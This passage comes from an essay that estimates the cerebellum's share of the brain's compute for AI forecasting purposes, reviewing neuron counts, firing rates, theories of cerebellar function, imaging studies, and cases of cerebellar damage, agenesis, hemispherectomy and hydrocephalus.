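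Granule cells could be important even if each one takes little compute to model, because tens of billions of them might do something very useful together. The Simons Foundation's *When Less Is More* (2017) describes how networks of granule cells can encode rich information even though each cell has so few synapses.

#### Could Purkinje cells make up the difference?

Purkinje cells might each take much more compute to model than other neurons, since they have some of the largest and most elaborate dendrites in the brain. But if there are 30 million Purkinje cells, cortical neurons outnumber them by more than 500 to 1. The two groups would need equal compute only if each Purkinje cell took over 500 times as much as a cortical neuron. If compute were proportional to the number of inputs, a Purkinje cell with 200,000 inputs would take about 30 times as much as a cortical neuron with 7,000, and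 all the Purkinje cells together would need about 5% of the cortex's total.

The choice of model affects the highest estimates most. The seven-layer network gives roughly 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. About 7e20 of that comes from modeling granule cells as if they were large cortical neurons, and 1.6e20 comes from the cortex.

### The share if every spike at a synapse costs the same

Counting spikes through synapses avoids counting inputs that a granule cell doesn't have, but it requires a firing rate for the cells sending signals in each region. The cells sending signals to Purkinje cells are mostly granule cells, so the Purkinje cells' own rapid firing, about 50 spikes a second in the model by Howarth and colleagues, makes little difference. Even if each of 30 million Purkinje cells had 1,000 output synapses, their spikes would reach synapses only 1.5e12 times a second, compared with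 at least 1.8e13 for granule cells firing 3 times a second.

The table shows the cerebellum's share of the spikes through synapses in the cerebellum and neocortex combined. It assumes 1.4e14 synapses in the neocortex, and in the cerebellum it counts only the synapses between granule and Purkinje cells.

| Assumption | With 6e12 cerebellar synapses | With 5e13 cerebellar synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Same firing rate in both regions | 4% | 26% |
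| Granule cells 3 spikes a second, cortical neurons 4 | 3% | 21% |
| Granule cells 3 spikes a second, cortical neurons 0.16 | 45% | 87% |
| Same firing rate, but only "active" Purkinje inputs count | under 1% | 4% |

The second row uses the rates that Howarth and colleagues assume for rats. The third keeps their granule-cell rate but replaces their cortical rate with Lennie's energy-based estimate for humans. This change alone raises the cerebellum's share of the total from a minor part to half or more.

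Combining an assumed rate for rats with a calculated rate for humans is questionable. If human cortical neurons fire much less often than rat ones, the same may be true of granule cells. The second row seems the fairer comparison because it takes both rates from the same study. But the third row is hard to rule out, because nobody has a good average rate for human granule cells. Howarth and colleagues used measured rates for the other cerebellar cells in their model but had to use an estimate for granule cells.

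#### How often do granule cells fire?

The older view, which goes back to the theories of David Marr and James Albus around 1970, is that each incoming pattern activates very few granule cells. Two similar situations then activate mostly different sets of cells, which makes it easier for Purkinje cells to learn a different response to each. Howarth and colleagues also describe the signal that reaches the Purkinje cells as a sparse code.

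More recent imaging in awake animals has often found large numbers of granule cells active together, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest versions of the theory. But this imaging doesn't measure firing rates directly. It usually tracks calcium inside the cells, which rises when they fire but is a poor guide to the exact number of spikes. Many cells could also be active during a movement and nearly silent for the rest of the day.

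Energy use can't settle whether granule-cell activity is sparse or dense, though it more or less settles that question for the cortex. In the rat model, about 80% of the cortex's signalling energy goes on spikes and synaptic signals, so doubling the firing rate would raise the energy needed by up to 80%. Doubling the granule-cell rate from 3 to 6 spikes a second raised the cerebellum's signalling energy by only 17%. If energy use kept rising linearly, granule cells could average about 20 spikes a second before the cerebellum's signalling energy doubled.

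Mossy fibres also add some uncertainty. They have only 2.8e11 synapses on granule cells, but they can fire quickly. At 50 spikes a second, which is a high guess, they would add 1.4e13 arrivals a second. This would nearly double the cerebellum's spike count in the second row's lower estimate, raising its share from 3% to about 5%. It would hardly change the higher estimate.

#### Silent synapses

Some synapses visible under a microscope have no measurable effect on the receiving cell. Howarth and colleagues use about 26,000 active inputs for a rat Purkinje cell, while AI Impacts quotes up to 200,000 inputs. The bottom row of the table uses the smaller number, which leaves the cerebellum contributing almost nothing to the total.

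The case for leaving out silent synapses is stronger if the estimate is for a system that has finished learning. A spike that arrives at a silent synapse changes nothing in the receiving cell, so a simulation can skip it. But if learning can activate silent synapses, a system that must keep learning might need to track them and perhaps spend some compute deciding which to activate. If some synapses in the cortex are silent too, the same adjustment should in principle apply there, but the table doesn't make it.

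Separating neurons by type can also give a higher total for the brain. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Martins and colleagues based on the activity of different types of neurons in different regions. It comes to 4.3e15 spikes through synapses per second, more than four times the top of Carlsmith's own range.

### Adding the two costs together

In a full mechanistic estimate, the cerebellum's share depends on whether firing decisions or signals at synapses take more compute. If all neurons average one spike a second and each neuron's firing decisions take 13 operations per millisecond, firing decisions need about 1.1e15 FLOP/s in total. Synapses need at most 1.9e14 FLOP/s, at one operation per spike through a synapse. The cerebellum's share is then about 72%, and the choice between the two synapse counts barely affects it.

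At 100 operations per spike, Carlsmith's upper figure, synapses account for most of the compute instead. The cortex's synapses need 1.4e16 FLOP/s, and the cerebellum's share drops to about 10% with the low synapse count or 29% with the high one. The cerebellum's share falls as an estimate allows more computation at each synapse. A more compute-intensive neuron model raises it back towards 80%, unless granule cells get a simpler model than other neurons.

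## Does thinking use the cerebellum?

If the cerebellum only coordinated movement, as neurologists long believed, an estimate for an AI that thinks but doesn't move could leave out four fifths of the brain's neurons. Doctors had described odd behaviour in patients with cerebellar disease since the 1830s. *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome* (Schmahmann and Sherman, 1998) explains that the field largely dismissed these early reports, most of which were anecdotes that no one had checked against the patients' brain tissue.

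Opinion began to shift in 1986, when Leiner and colleagues proposed that the newest parts of the human cerebellum do for skilled thinking what the older parts do for skilled movement. Many researchers now accept that the cerebellum has some role in thought, but they disagree about what that role is. Some think it applies a single general operation to both thoughts and movements, in which case a thinking machine would need to perform that operation too. Others think it only makes thinking faster or smoother, and that the cortex could reach the same answers without it.

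### Learning to predict from patterns

Marr and Albus began the best-known theory of the cerebellum's circuit, and Masao Ito later extended it. *Universal Transform or Multiple Functionality?* (Diedrichsen, King and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory to two ideas. The first is that signals from the cortex fan out onto a much larger number of granule cells, at least a thousand for every fibre that leaves the cortex on this route, so that each situation produces its own detailed pattern of activity. The second is that each Purkinje cell, besides its input from about 175,000 parallel fibres, receives a teaching signal through one "climbing fibre" from the inferior olive, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem.

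A common laboratory example is an animal that hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye. According to the theory, it learns to blink in time like this:

1. The tone sets off activity in the granule cells, in a pattern that changes from moment to moment while the tone lasts.
2. The puff activates the climbing fibre.
3. The climbing fibre's signal weakens the synapses of whichever parallel fibres were active just beforehand.
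4. The next time the tone plays, the same pattern excites the Purkinje cell less, and its firing drops shortly before the puff is due.
5. Purkinje cells inhibit the cerebellum's output neurons, so this drop releases them, and the animal blinks.
6. The output neurons also inhibit the inferior olive, so the teaching signal fades as the animal learns.

In simplified form, the arithmetic for each Purkinje cell is:

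input = sum over parallel fibres of (activity × synaptic weight)

change in a weight = −learning rate × climbing-fibre signal × that fibre's recent activity

The Purkinje cell ends up predicting its climbing-fibre signal from the surrounding context. Diedrichsen and colleagues consider this a compelling account of simple learned movements.

Copying this circuit would take little compute per connection. With 6e12 to 5e13 synapses, granule cells firing 3 times a second, and one operation per arriving spike, summing the inputs would take about 2e13 to 1.5e14 FLOP/s, plus a few operations whenever a weight changes. That is far below the 9e14 FLOP/s needed if every cerebellar neuron gets the same 13 operations per millisecond. But the saving depends on computing only when a spike arrives. A conventional artificial network that recalculated every connection 100 times a second would need 6e14 to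 5e15 FLOP/s.

An engineer might not want to copy the cerebellum's circuit. In the theory, only one layer of synapses learns, so the granule cells have to spread signals out widely enough for a weighted sum to distinguish one situation from another. Artificial networks learn in many layers at once, so they may be able to separate the same situations with far fewer units.

### Predicting the result of an action

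A second theory describes the cerebellum's job rather than its wiring. When someone reaches for a cup, signals from the arm take time to get back to the brain, and by then the arm has moved on. A "forward model" fills the gap. It takes a copy of the command that the brain has just sent, combines it with the arm's current position and speed, and predicts where the arm will be next:

predicted next state = f(current state, command)

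The brain can then correct a reach before the feedback arrives. When the feedback does arrive, any difference between the prediction and the result serves as an error signal for improving f. The theory accounts well for some of the patients' movement problems. For example, they struggle to allow for how swinging the forearm jolts the upper arm, and to learn to move in an unfamiliar environment.

The compute this needs depends on how complicated f is, which has no fixed relation to the number of granule cells. Textbook methods for calculating the forces in a rigid robot arm with six joints take under 2,000 operations per step, or under 2e6 FLOP/s at a thousand steps a second. A human body is much harder to predict, and the cerebellum has to learn its model from experience, but a replacement could still need far less than 2e13 FLOP/s.

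Researchers have extended the idea to language, where the "next state" might be the words likely to follow. Diedrichsen and colleagues report some evidence for this, but they also ask what the error signal for meaning would be, and how the cerebellum's predictions would differ from those the cortex can make alone. The second question matters for AI because a language model already uses its compute to predict the next word. If that is the cerebellum's contribution to language, the model might not need a separate part for it.

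### One operation or several

The cortex's layers and cell types vary from region to region, but the cerebellum's circuit looks much the same everywhere. Schmahmann used this uniformity to argue for a "universal cerebellar transform", a single operation that the cerebellum applies to whatever signals it receives. Damage to the parts that receive signals about movement makes movements overshoot or undershoot, which neurologists call dysmetria. On this view, damage to the parts that receive signals about ideas should cause a "dysmetria of thought".

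But identical circuits can do different jobs. Diedrichsen and colleagues call this alternative "multiple functionality". For example, a forward model might describe what the cerebellum does for the arm, while its work on language needs a different description. They also point out that researchers made very little progress in testing candidates for the universal transform in the two decades after Schmahmann named it. One candidate, precise timing, is easy to test by having a patient tap a rhythm. But thinking of a verb that goes with "apple" also reliably activates the cerebellum, and it is much less clear why that would require precise timing.

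If the cerebellum performs the same operation in every task, one good artificial version of that operation could replace it in all of them, and researchers could estimate the compute required from the movements that neuroscientists understand best. If it performs different operations in different tasks, the compute needed to replace its role in movement would be a poor guide to the compute needed to replace its role in reasoning.

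In *The Cerebellum Beyond Motor Control*, Bricken (2022) argues that the cerebellum performs a distinct and crucial operation that goes far beyond movement. He mentions a theory that this operation might be Sparse Distributed Memory, a model of storage in which a cue retrieves many stored patterns at once, weighted by their similarity to the cue. Bricken says this model closely approximates attention, the step in a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that determines which earlier words to draw on. If he is right, current AI systems may already contain a version of the cerebellum's operation, and their compute already includes it. But a mathematical resemblance is weak evidence about what granule cells do, and it doesn't show that the cerebellum and attention need similar amounts of compute.

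The remaining view is that the cerebellum speeds up work the cortex could do alone. The cortex works something out slowly, the cerebellum learns to produce the same result quickly, and the task becomes automatic. Without the cerebellum, the cortex could still do the work but would take longer, which matters to an estimate because FLOP/s measures speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cortex takes ten minutes to solve a problem with the cerebellum's help and twenty without it. A machine that imitates only the cortex would have to run twice as fast to finish in ten minutes, so its FLOP/s would double. If the cerebellum's own share is less than that increase, leaving it out of the estimate makes the total larger.

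### Which parts of the cerebellum are connected to thinking

Tracing nerve fibres in monkeys gave anatomists a reason to take these ideas seriously. The cortex sends signals to the cerebellum through the pons, part of the brainstem, and receives signals back through the thalamus. King and Shahshahani (2023) describe these connections as closed loops, in which an area of cortex receives signals from the same part of the cerebellum it sends them to. Many of the loops involve frontal and parietal areas that have no direct role in movement.

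Researchers can't trace fibres this way in living people, so Buckner, Krienen and colleagues (2011) estimated the connections indirectly in *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*. They scanned 1,000 healthy young adults at rest, recorded the slow rises and falls in blood oxygen across the brain, and matched each point in the cerebellum to the cortical network whose fluctuations most resembled its own. Most of the cerebellum matched association cortex, according to FreeSurfer's *Cerebellar Parcellation Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, a summary from the software project that distributes the map. A network that takes up more of the cortex generally takes up more of the cerebellum too, though the primary visual cortex is among the exceptions.

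A later review, *Cerebellar Contributions to Major Depression*, interprets the same study as linking about half of the cerebellar cortex to higher cognitive and emotional functions. If the other half could be excluded, the cerebellum's compute, assuming equal compute per neuron, would fall from 9e14 to about 4.5e14 FLOP/s, still more than twice the cortex's 2e14. If we instead count spikes through synapses, using firing rates from the same rat study for both regions, the half linked to thought would account for only about 1.5% to 10% of the two regions' combined total. The map is therefore stronger evidence against excluding the whole cerebellum as "motor" than for any particular estimate of how much compute it adds.

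The method also assigns each point to only one network, even if it matches several almost equally well, according to *Resting state cortico-cerebellar functional connectivity networks*. This can hide real connections. For example, Buckner's map has no clear language network. According to *The detailed organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, this is probably because the language areas lie next to a much larger network and the analysis blurred the two together.

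### Scans of people doing many tasks

King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery*, scanned people doing tasks instead of resting. Each of the 24 volunteers practised for about ten hours and then spent about five and a half hours in the scanner, doing 26 tasks with 47 variations. The tasks ranged from tapping out finger sequences to working out what a character in a story believes. Volunteers did each task in short blocks, and the team measured all the tasks against a common baseline so that it could compare any two.

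Moving a hand or the eyes activates the cerebellum too, so the team estimated and removed the activity from button presses and eye movements. Clear patterns remained across most of the cerebellum, and more than 95% of the possible pairs of task variations produced patterns that could be told apart. Bricken quotes a neuroscientist who says that the cerebellum "lights up for almost every task", but looking passively at pictures, such as sad faces, produced little activity.

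The team used these patterns to divide the cerebellum into ten regions, then tested the borders on a separate set of tasks. The correlation in activity between two points was 0.13 higher when they were in the same region than when they were the same distance apart but on either side of a border. For the traditional anatomical divisions, the difference was only 0.03. Activity in some regions mainly followed hand or eye movements, while other regions responded to things like mental arithmetic, verbal fluency, stories or recalling one's own past.

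Other imaging studies also link the cerebellum to thinking. *A bias-accounting meta-analytic approach refines and expands the cerebellar behavioral topography* pools many earlier studies and finds that language, working memory and social cognition activate consistent locations in the cerebellum. *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* identifies regions that respond to many kinds of tasks that require mental control, such as switching between rules or suppressing a habitual response. Work on reward is at an earlier stage, but The Transmitter's *Cerebellum responds to language like cortical areas* lists social reward among the functions that studies have linked to the cerebellum in the past decade.

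This activity could be less informative than it looks. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which in the cerebellum mostly reflect activity in the mossy fibres and granule cells. Diedrichsen and colleagues cite experiments in which even large changes in Purkinje-cell firing had no measurable effect on blood flow. A scan can therefore show that the cortex is sending signals to part of the cerebellum without showing whether the cerebellum sends back anything useful. For example, the cortex might send the cerebellum information about a chess problem even if the cerebellum has no effect on the next move.

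### A language area in the cerebellum

The most specific evidence so far concerns language. *The cerebellar components of the human language network* (Casto, Poliak and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans that Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT had collected over 15 years. In data from 754 people, four cerebellar regions responded both when people read and when they listened. Tests on 732 people showed that one of these regions responded to language but not to a range of other tasks, including movement, arithmetic, music, and videos of faces and bodies.

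This region behaved much like the language areas in the cortex. It was active both when people produced language and when they understood it, and it responded more strongly to complex or surprising sentences. However, sentences with normal grammar but invented words, like those in "Jabberwocky", activated it less than they did the cortical areas. This hints that the cerebellum does some language processing of its own, but it could also mean that the cortex sends it only some of its signals. Diedrichsen told The Transmitter that the dense connections from the left hemisphere make it hard to separate the cerebellum's input from its own computation.

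The other three regions also responded to some non-linguistic tasks. Fedorenko suggested to MIT News that parts of the cerebellum may connect language with other kinds of information. A simpler possibility is that some of these parts respond to mental effort. *The Extended Language Network* identifies 22 regions across the brain that respond to language. All but two responded little during a difficult task without words, and those two were both in the cerebellum.

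In a September 2026 preprint, *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues tested whether the cerebellum's language areas develop because of input from the cortex. Each side of the cerebellum is mainly connected to the opposite side of the cortex, so the left hemisphere's language areas would normally shape the right cerebellum. The researchers scanned two people who developed without those areas, one of whom had no left hemisphere. In both, the right cerebellum still responded to language, which makes it harder to explain the activity as merely reflecting signals from the left cortex. However, signals might still reach it from the right hemisphere by a less common route, and the researchers say they have no evidence that the cerebellar areas in these two people contribute to language.

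Fedorenko has asked whether the cerebellar region is fully redundant with the cortical ones. If it is, an AI that could do the cortex's part would not need an equivalent of it. Even if the region contributes something unique, its share of the compute for language could be anything from trivial to large, because its response in a scanner doesn't measure how much computation it does.

### Thinking after damage in adulthood

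Patients with cerebellar damage provide a more direct test. Schmahmann and Sherman examined 20 of them over seven years, all adults except for a boy of 12. Thirteen had had strokes, three had inflammation of the cerebellum after an infection, three had a wasting disease, and one had had a tumour removed. Schmahmann and Sherman didn't choose patients for having trouble thinking, and they excluded anyone with signs of damage elsewhere in the brain, a psychiatric history or another major neurological illness.

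In simple bedside tests, 18 of the 20 patients had difficulty with executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks, and 19 had difficulty drawing or copying diagrams. Fifteen showed changes in behaviour or personality, such as flat emotions or inappropriate jokes. None had the classic language loss that follows a stroke in the cortex, and their memory for the distant past was largely intact.

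Most patients also took standard tests, which compare each person with others of the same age. A z-score of −1 is one standard deviation below average, or 15 points on an IQ test.

| Test | Average z-score | Patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal IQ | −0.93 | 15 |
| Performance IQ (mostly visual puzzles) | −1.3 | 13 |
| Listing words that begin with a given letter | −2.7 | 16 |
| Copying a complex figure | −5.9 | 13 |
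| Naming pictures | −1.4 | 13 |
| Repeating digits backwards | −0.61 | 15 |
| Saying what two things have in common | −0.42 | 16 |
| Recalling a story after a delay | −0.42 | 14 |
| Defining words | −0.13 | 10 |

The last four differences were too small to rule out chance. Poor hand control doesn't seem to explain the largest deficit, in copying a figure, because the patients generally drew the lines well enough but failed to organise the figure. When they solved mazes on paper, they made planning errors, such as going down blocked paths. Clumsiness also can't explain the low Verbal IQ, since patients answered aloud and without a time limit. The effects also depended on where the damage was. Patients with damage only to the front of the cerebellum, where movement is well represented, had few problems with thinking.

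The study has no comparison group of patients with other kinds of stroke, which would help separate the effects of cerebellar damage from those of being seriously ill. Most of the strokes were no more than a month old. On the other hand, comparing the patients with the average person may understate what they lost, because they averaged nearly 14 years of education and had probably started at or above the norm.

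The results only partly fit the shortcut view. Scores were among the worst for listing words, which is timed, but almost normal for defining words without time pressure. One woman, who worked for an investment company, noticed that financial decisions that had been second nature now took effort, and that she could keep only one or two ideas in mind at once. Losing a set of automatic mental skills might feel roughly like that. But someone who only thinks more slowly should still get through a maze without going down blocked paths, and should not lose 14 points of untimed Verbal IQ.

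It is also somewhat unclear which tissue was failing. Doctors scanned brain blood flow or metabolism in three of the patients, and in all three, association areas of the cortex were underactive too. An undamaged region can become less active when it loses its usual input. Schmahmann and Sherman acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of losing the cerebellum's own contribution from the effects on cortical areas that had lost their connections with it. If the cortex was the main problem, the cerebellum might have been supplying a signal that is vital but takes very little compute to produce, like a computer's clock signal.

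### Do mild deficits mean a minor role?

These patients could still converse, remember and reason, which is an argument for leaving the cerebellum out. Severe language problems are uncommon after cerebellar damage in adults, though subtle ones are frequent, according to *The cerebellum and cognitive neural networks*. Many patients also recovered. Schmahmann and Sherman retested four of them one to nine months after their illness began, and most of their average scores were back in the normal range. One, a lawyer, had lost almost the whole right side of his cerebellum and part of the left, yet nine months later his Verbal IQ was above average. Equally severe damage to the language areas of the cortex would usually leave a much worse problem. The cerebellum therefore seems to support thinking without being essential to it.

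This seems broadly right about patients, but it doesn't justify leaving the cerebellum out of an estimate. A deficit that is mild for a patient can be large for an AI that has to match skilled people. Someone at the 90th percentile who lost one standard deviation, the average loss on the IQ tests, would fall to about the 61st. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, so a system with the same weakness would probably not meet it. Patients improve over time but may not recover fully. Executive function in the four retested patients remained about one standard deviation below average, and practice with the tests may account for some of their improvement.

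We can't infer how much compute the cerebellum uses for thinking from the severity of the patients' deficits. Even if it plays only a supporting role, improving many kinds of thinking a little, that might still require billions of granule cells. If the patients had lost the ability to reason altogether, this would have shown that reasoning depends on some signal from the cerebellum, but not that producing the signal takes 9e14 FLOP/s, or even 2e13.

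Recovery is ambiguous too. Either the cortex or the surviving parts of the cerebellum may have taken over the lost function, since 11 of the 20 patients had strokes on one side only. In adults, the cerebellum could also have helped train the cortex for decades before the stroke, so they may keep abilities they could not have acquired without it. How well these patients think after losing part of the cerebellum could therefore be quite different from how well they would think if they had never had one.

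## What do people missing large parts of the brain show?

Some people are born without a cerebellum, and others live with half a cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain, including the cortex) after surgery for epilepsy. In people with hydrocephalus, fluid can fill much of the space inside the skull. Such cases can inform compute estimates because if someone can do a task without a region, the rest of the brain is enough for that task. Writers have cited these people as proof that a mind needs much less tissue than a normal brain contains, but the strength of this evidence depends heavily on how carefully each person was tested and how much tissue is actually missing.

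### People born without a cerebellum

In cerebellar agenesis, the cerebellum never develops, or leaves only a remnant. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who had been dizzy and unsteady on her feet for more than 20 years. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been, and the arteries that normally supply it were missing. She first stood unaided at 4 and walked at 7, and her speech was unintelligible until she was 6. She never ran or jumped. As an adult she slurred her words but understood and used them normally, and she had married and had a daughter. Yu and colleagues call her mental impairment mild. She had never gone to school, which would lower most people's intelligence test scores even if their cerebellum were intact.

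Yu and colleagues found only eight earlier reports of living patients. Of the nine patients, three had normal mental development, and just one had a completely normal neurological examination.

An older case led people to think that someone can live normally without a cerebellum. A man known as H.C. died in London in 1939, aged 76, and anatomists who dissected his body found that he had no cerebellum. His brain went into the teaching collection at Cambridge, where staff came to believe that he had moved normally. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth, because nobody seemed to have any record of how H.C. had moved.

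Boyd's *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* (2010) describes a folder of records, found later, that had belonged to his father, an anatomist who studied the brain. It contained H.C.'s death certificate, which lists his occupation as manual labourer, and notes from the hospital where he spent his last nine years. A neurologist there described him as a simple man with slow, slurred speech, a fair memory and limited general knowledge, who could get around unassisted. But H.C. was already 67 and had a diagnosis of dementia, so we can learn little from the notes about his abilities at 30. He also had a small nodule of cerebellar tissue.

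In *Life without a cerebellum*, a commentary on Boyd's paper, Lemon and Edgley (2010) accept that H.C. led a long and useful life but doubt that he was as agile as the roof-climbing labourer of legend. They compare him with H.K., a woman whom doctors studied while she was alive. Doctors discovered when she was 59, after she suddenly lost her hearing, that her cerebellum had almost entirely failed to develop. She worked in an electronics workshop but had never learned to read or write, and tests found mild to moderate problems with IQ, planning, memory and attention. She also failed to learn to blink before a puff of air, which animals need the cerebellum to learn.

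*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes two patients in Canada who had no cerebellum. One, a 55-year-old accountant, may be the case most relevant to human-level AI, because accountancy is the kind of mainly non-physical occupation that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers. She came to Leck and Pickett with back pain. Doctors had diagnosed her with cerebral palsy when she was 2, because of her poor movement and delayed development, but had never scanned her brain. The other patient was a retired mechanic of 70 whose mother had taken him out of school after fifth grade. Leck and Pickett don't report any cognitive tests, so we don't know how quickly or how well the accountant worked.

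If every neuron needs the same compute, the accountant did her job with a fifth of the usual amount. If compute instead depends on how many spikes pass through synapses, and firing rates are similar in the cerebellum and cortex, she used only 3% to 26% less than usual.

#### How typical are the mild cases?

Other patients have fared worse. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 26-year-old woman with mild intellectual disability and a 61-year-old man with moderate intellectual disability. Both had only a small remnant of the cerebellum, and the brain above it looked normal. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man whose severe delays in childhood and adolescence improved over the years.

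*Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) reviews many of these cases and finds little agreement. Some reports describe people with no intellectual disability, including a 22-year-old man whose only problems were with movement, while others describe trouble with planning, language, memory and social understanding. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how thoroughly doctors tested each patient.

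In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call the story of a person living normally without a cerebellum a "neuromyth". They write that every well-studied case involved some impairment of both movement and thinking. They also argue that a normal test score can hide a loss, because people may compensate by using other parts of the brain and their own strategies. Such a person might pass the test yet struggle to learn something new or to do their best work.

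Even a clear impairment may have another cause. Lemon and Edgley note that poor motor control can hold back a child's mental development and interfere with the tests. The brain may also have other abnormalities that scans miss. On the other hand, people born without a cerebellum have much milder movement problems than adults who suddenly lose the use of it, so the rest of the brain must be able to take over some of the cerebellum's work if it starts early enough.

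### Early injury to the cerebellum

Fiez and Stoodley report that cerebellar injury early in life, most commonly from preterm birth or the treatment of a tumour called medulloblastoma, frequently leads to lasting cognitive impairments. We would not expect this if the cortex could develop well without a cerebellum. Among children born with a malformed cerebellum, those with more severe malformations generally do worse. Almost everyone with an underdeveloped cerebellum has both cognitive and motor impairments, according to *Consensus Paper: Cerebellar Development*.

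These groups don't show clearly what the cerebellum does, because preterm birth can injure other parts of the brain and treatment for medulloblastoma often includes radiation. The girl Costanzo and colleagues followed for ten years is an extreme example. She had a mild intellectual impairment at 5, her verbal memory had declined by 11, and by 15 she was too uncooperative to take most of the tests. But she also had a malformed cortex, epilepsy and two rare variants of a gene associated with cognitive and psychiatric problems, and she still had some of her cerebellum. It is hard to say how much of her decline the missing part caused.

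The pattern fits the idea that the cerebellum matters most while a person is learning. Fiez and Stoodley suggest it is a "learning machine" for the cortex, using errors to improve the cortex's skills. As with the hippocampus, an AI might then need an equivalent during training but not afterwards. The accountant's career shows that a person can learn a profession without this help, but she may have needed more practice than her colleagues.

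### Living with one hemisphere

When drugs fail to control severe epilepsy that comes from one side of the brain, surgeons sometimes perform a hemispherectomy. They either remove the whole cerebral hemisphere, often with the structures beneath its cortex, or remove part of it and disconnect the rest from the healthy side. Half the cortex has only 8 billion neurons, or about 9% of the brain's total, so these patients keep far more than half of their neurons, although people often say they have half a brain. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which the operation leaves in place.

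The missing share is much closer to half if compute scales with the number of synapses, because most synapses are in the cortex. The operation may also leave part of the cerebellum largely inactive. In two patients whose surgeons had disconnected the right hemisphere, blood flow also fell on the opposite side of the cerebellum, according to *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness in the isolated hemisphere*.

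Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues studied six adults who had the operation as children (*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, 2019). The table gives their scores on the verbal and perceptual parts of an intelligence test with a population average of 100.

| Age when tested | Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
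|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| 22 | Left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| 22 | Left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| 31 | Right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| 20 | Right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| 21 | Right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |

The verbal scores average about 105, slightly above the general population's average. Both people without a left hemisphere, which normally handles most language, scored above 100. The perceptual scores average only 85, around the 16th percentile. Some of that gap may come from problems with sight and movement, because losing a hemisphere usually removes half of the visual field and weakens one side of the body.

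Kliemann and colleagues chose these people because they were doing well. *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere*, which the same group published in 2021, reports an average IQ of 94 for three people without a right hemisphere. All three had finished high school. Neither they nor a fourth patient, who had no left hemisphere, had consistent problems on tests of social and emotional skills, but all four described some everyday difficulties, such as having few friends or misreading body language.

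Outcomes in less selected groups are much worse. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, an essay on people who seem to manage with very little brain, cites a 2013 study by Moosa and colleagues in which only 5 of the 24 patients over 18 had paid work. It also cites a 2003 study by Devlin and colleagues of 33 patients, most of them young children. Surgery caused no large decline in their abilities, but many already had severe delays. Years of seizures and the underlying disease had damaged these children's brains before surgery, so we can't infer from their low scores what one healthy hemisphere could do.

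#### Normal networks in a single hemisphere

Kliemann and colleagues scanned the six patients at rest to see how the remaining hemisphere works without the other. They looked for the usual cortical networks, most of which have a part in each hemisphere. Activity in areas of the same network was as closely linked in the patients as in 1,482 healthy people. Links between different networks were unusually strong, and in four of the six patients they were above the 95th percentile of the healthy group. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found the same increase in a middle-aged man who had lost the use of one hemisphere to a stroke as an adult.

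The networks may be less separate because they have less tissue and have to share it. Alternatively, the operation may have made them harder to keep separate, which would be a harm and not a way of coping. Normal networks are weaker evidence of function than they seem, because even a disconnected hemisphere has them, though it contributes nothing to what the patient says or does. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere after hemispherotomy* reports broadly normal connectivity patterns in hemispheres that surgeons had cut off from the rest of the brain.

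#### Words and faces

Behaviour is a more direct test. In most adults the left hemisphere is better at recognising words, and the right is often better at recognising faces. Granovetter, Robert and colleagues tested whether 40 patients with only one hemisphere could recognise both, in *With Childhood Hemispherectomy, One Hemisphere Can Support--But is Suboptimal for--Word and Face Recognition*. Participants saw pairs of words or faces and said whether the two were the same. The researchers told Pitt Med, in *Overheard*, that the patients were right about 80% of the time for both, whichever hemisphere they had left. ZME Science, in *As children these people literally lost half their brains*, puts this about 10% below people with two hemispheres.

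These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing alone would give a score of about 50%. If the healthy participants scored about 90%, the patients made roughly twice as many mistakes. Even so, either hemisphere can take on work that is normally done mainly by the other, much as the visual cortex takes on other tasks in blind people.

### Hydrocephalus and the story of the missing brain

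In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the brain's internal cavities and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. In 2007, Feuillet and colleagues described a French civil servant, married with children, whose scans showed a thin layer of brain around an enormous pool of fluid. His IQ was 75, around the 5th percentile, which retellings sometimes leave out.

The British doctor John Lorber made more dramatic claims. He described a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who had, in the words of a 1980 article in *Science*, "virtually no brain". Lorber also said that half of the patients whose skulls were at least 95% fluid had IQs above 100, which is the same share as in the general population.

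*Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* gives several reasons to doubt Lorber's evidence. Lorber apparently never published the student's scans or said which IQ test he had taken. He was also looking for unusual patients, so his sample did not represent people with the condition well. Some writers cite a later paper in support, but it used images copied from elsewhere, and the journal retracted it.

The scans also could not show how much tissue was gone. A brain squeezed into 5% of the skull may have lost less than 95% of its neurons. According to the essay, which draws on the anthropologist John Hawks, 1970s scanners could not reliably measure a layer of cortex said to be 1 mm thick. A normal cortex is only about 2 mm thick, so even a real 1 mm layer could contain half the usual tissue, or more if the pressure had packed the neurons closer together.

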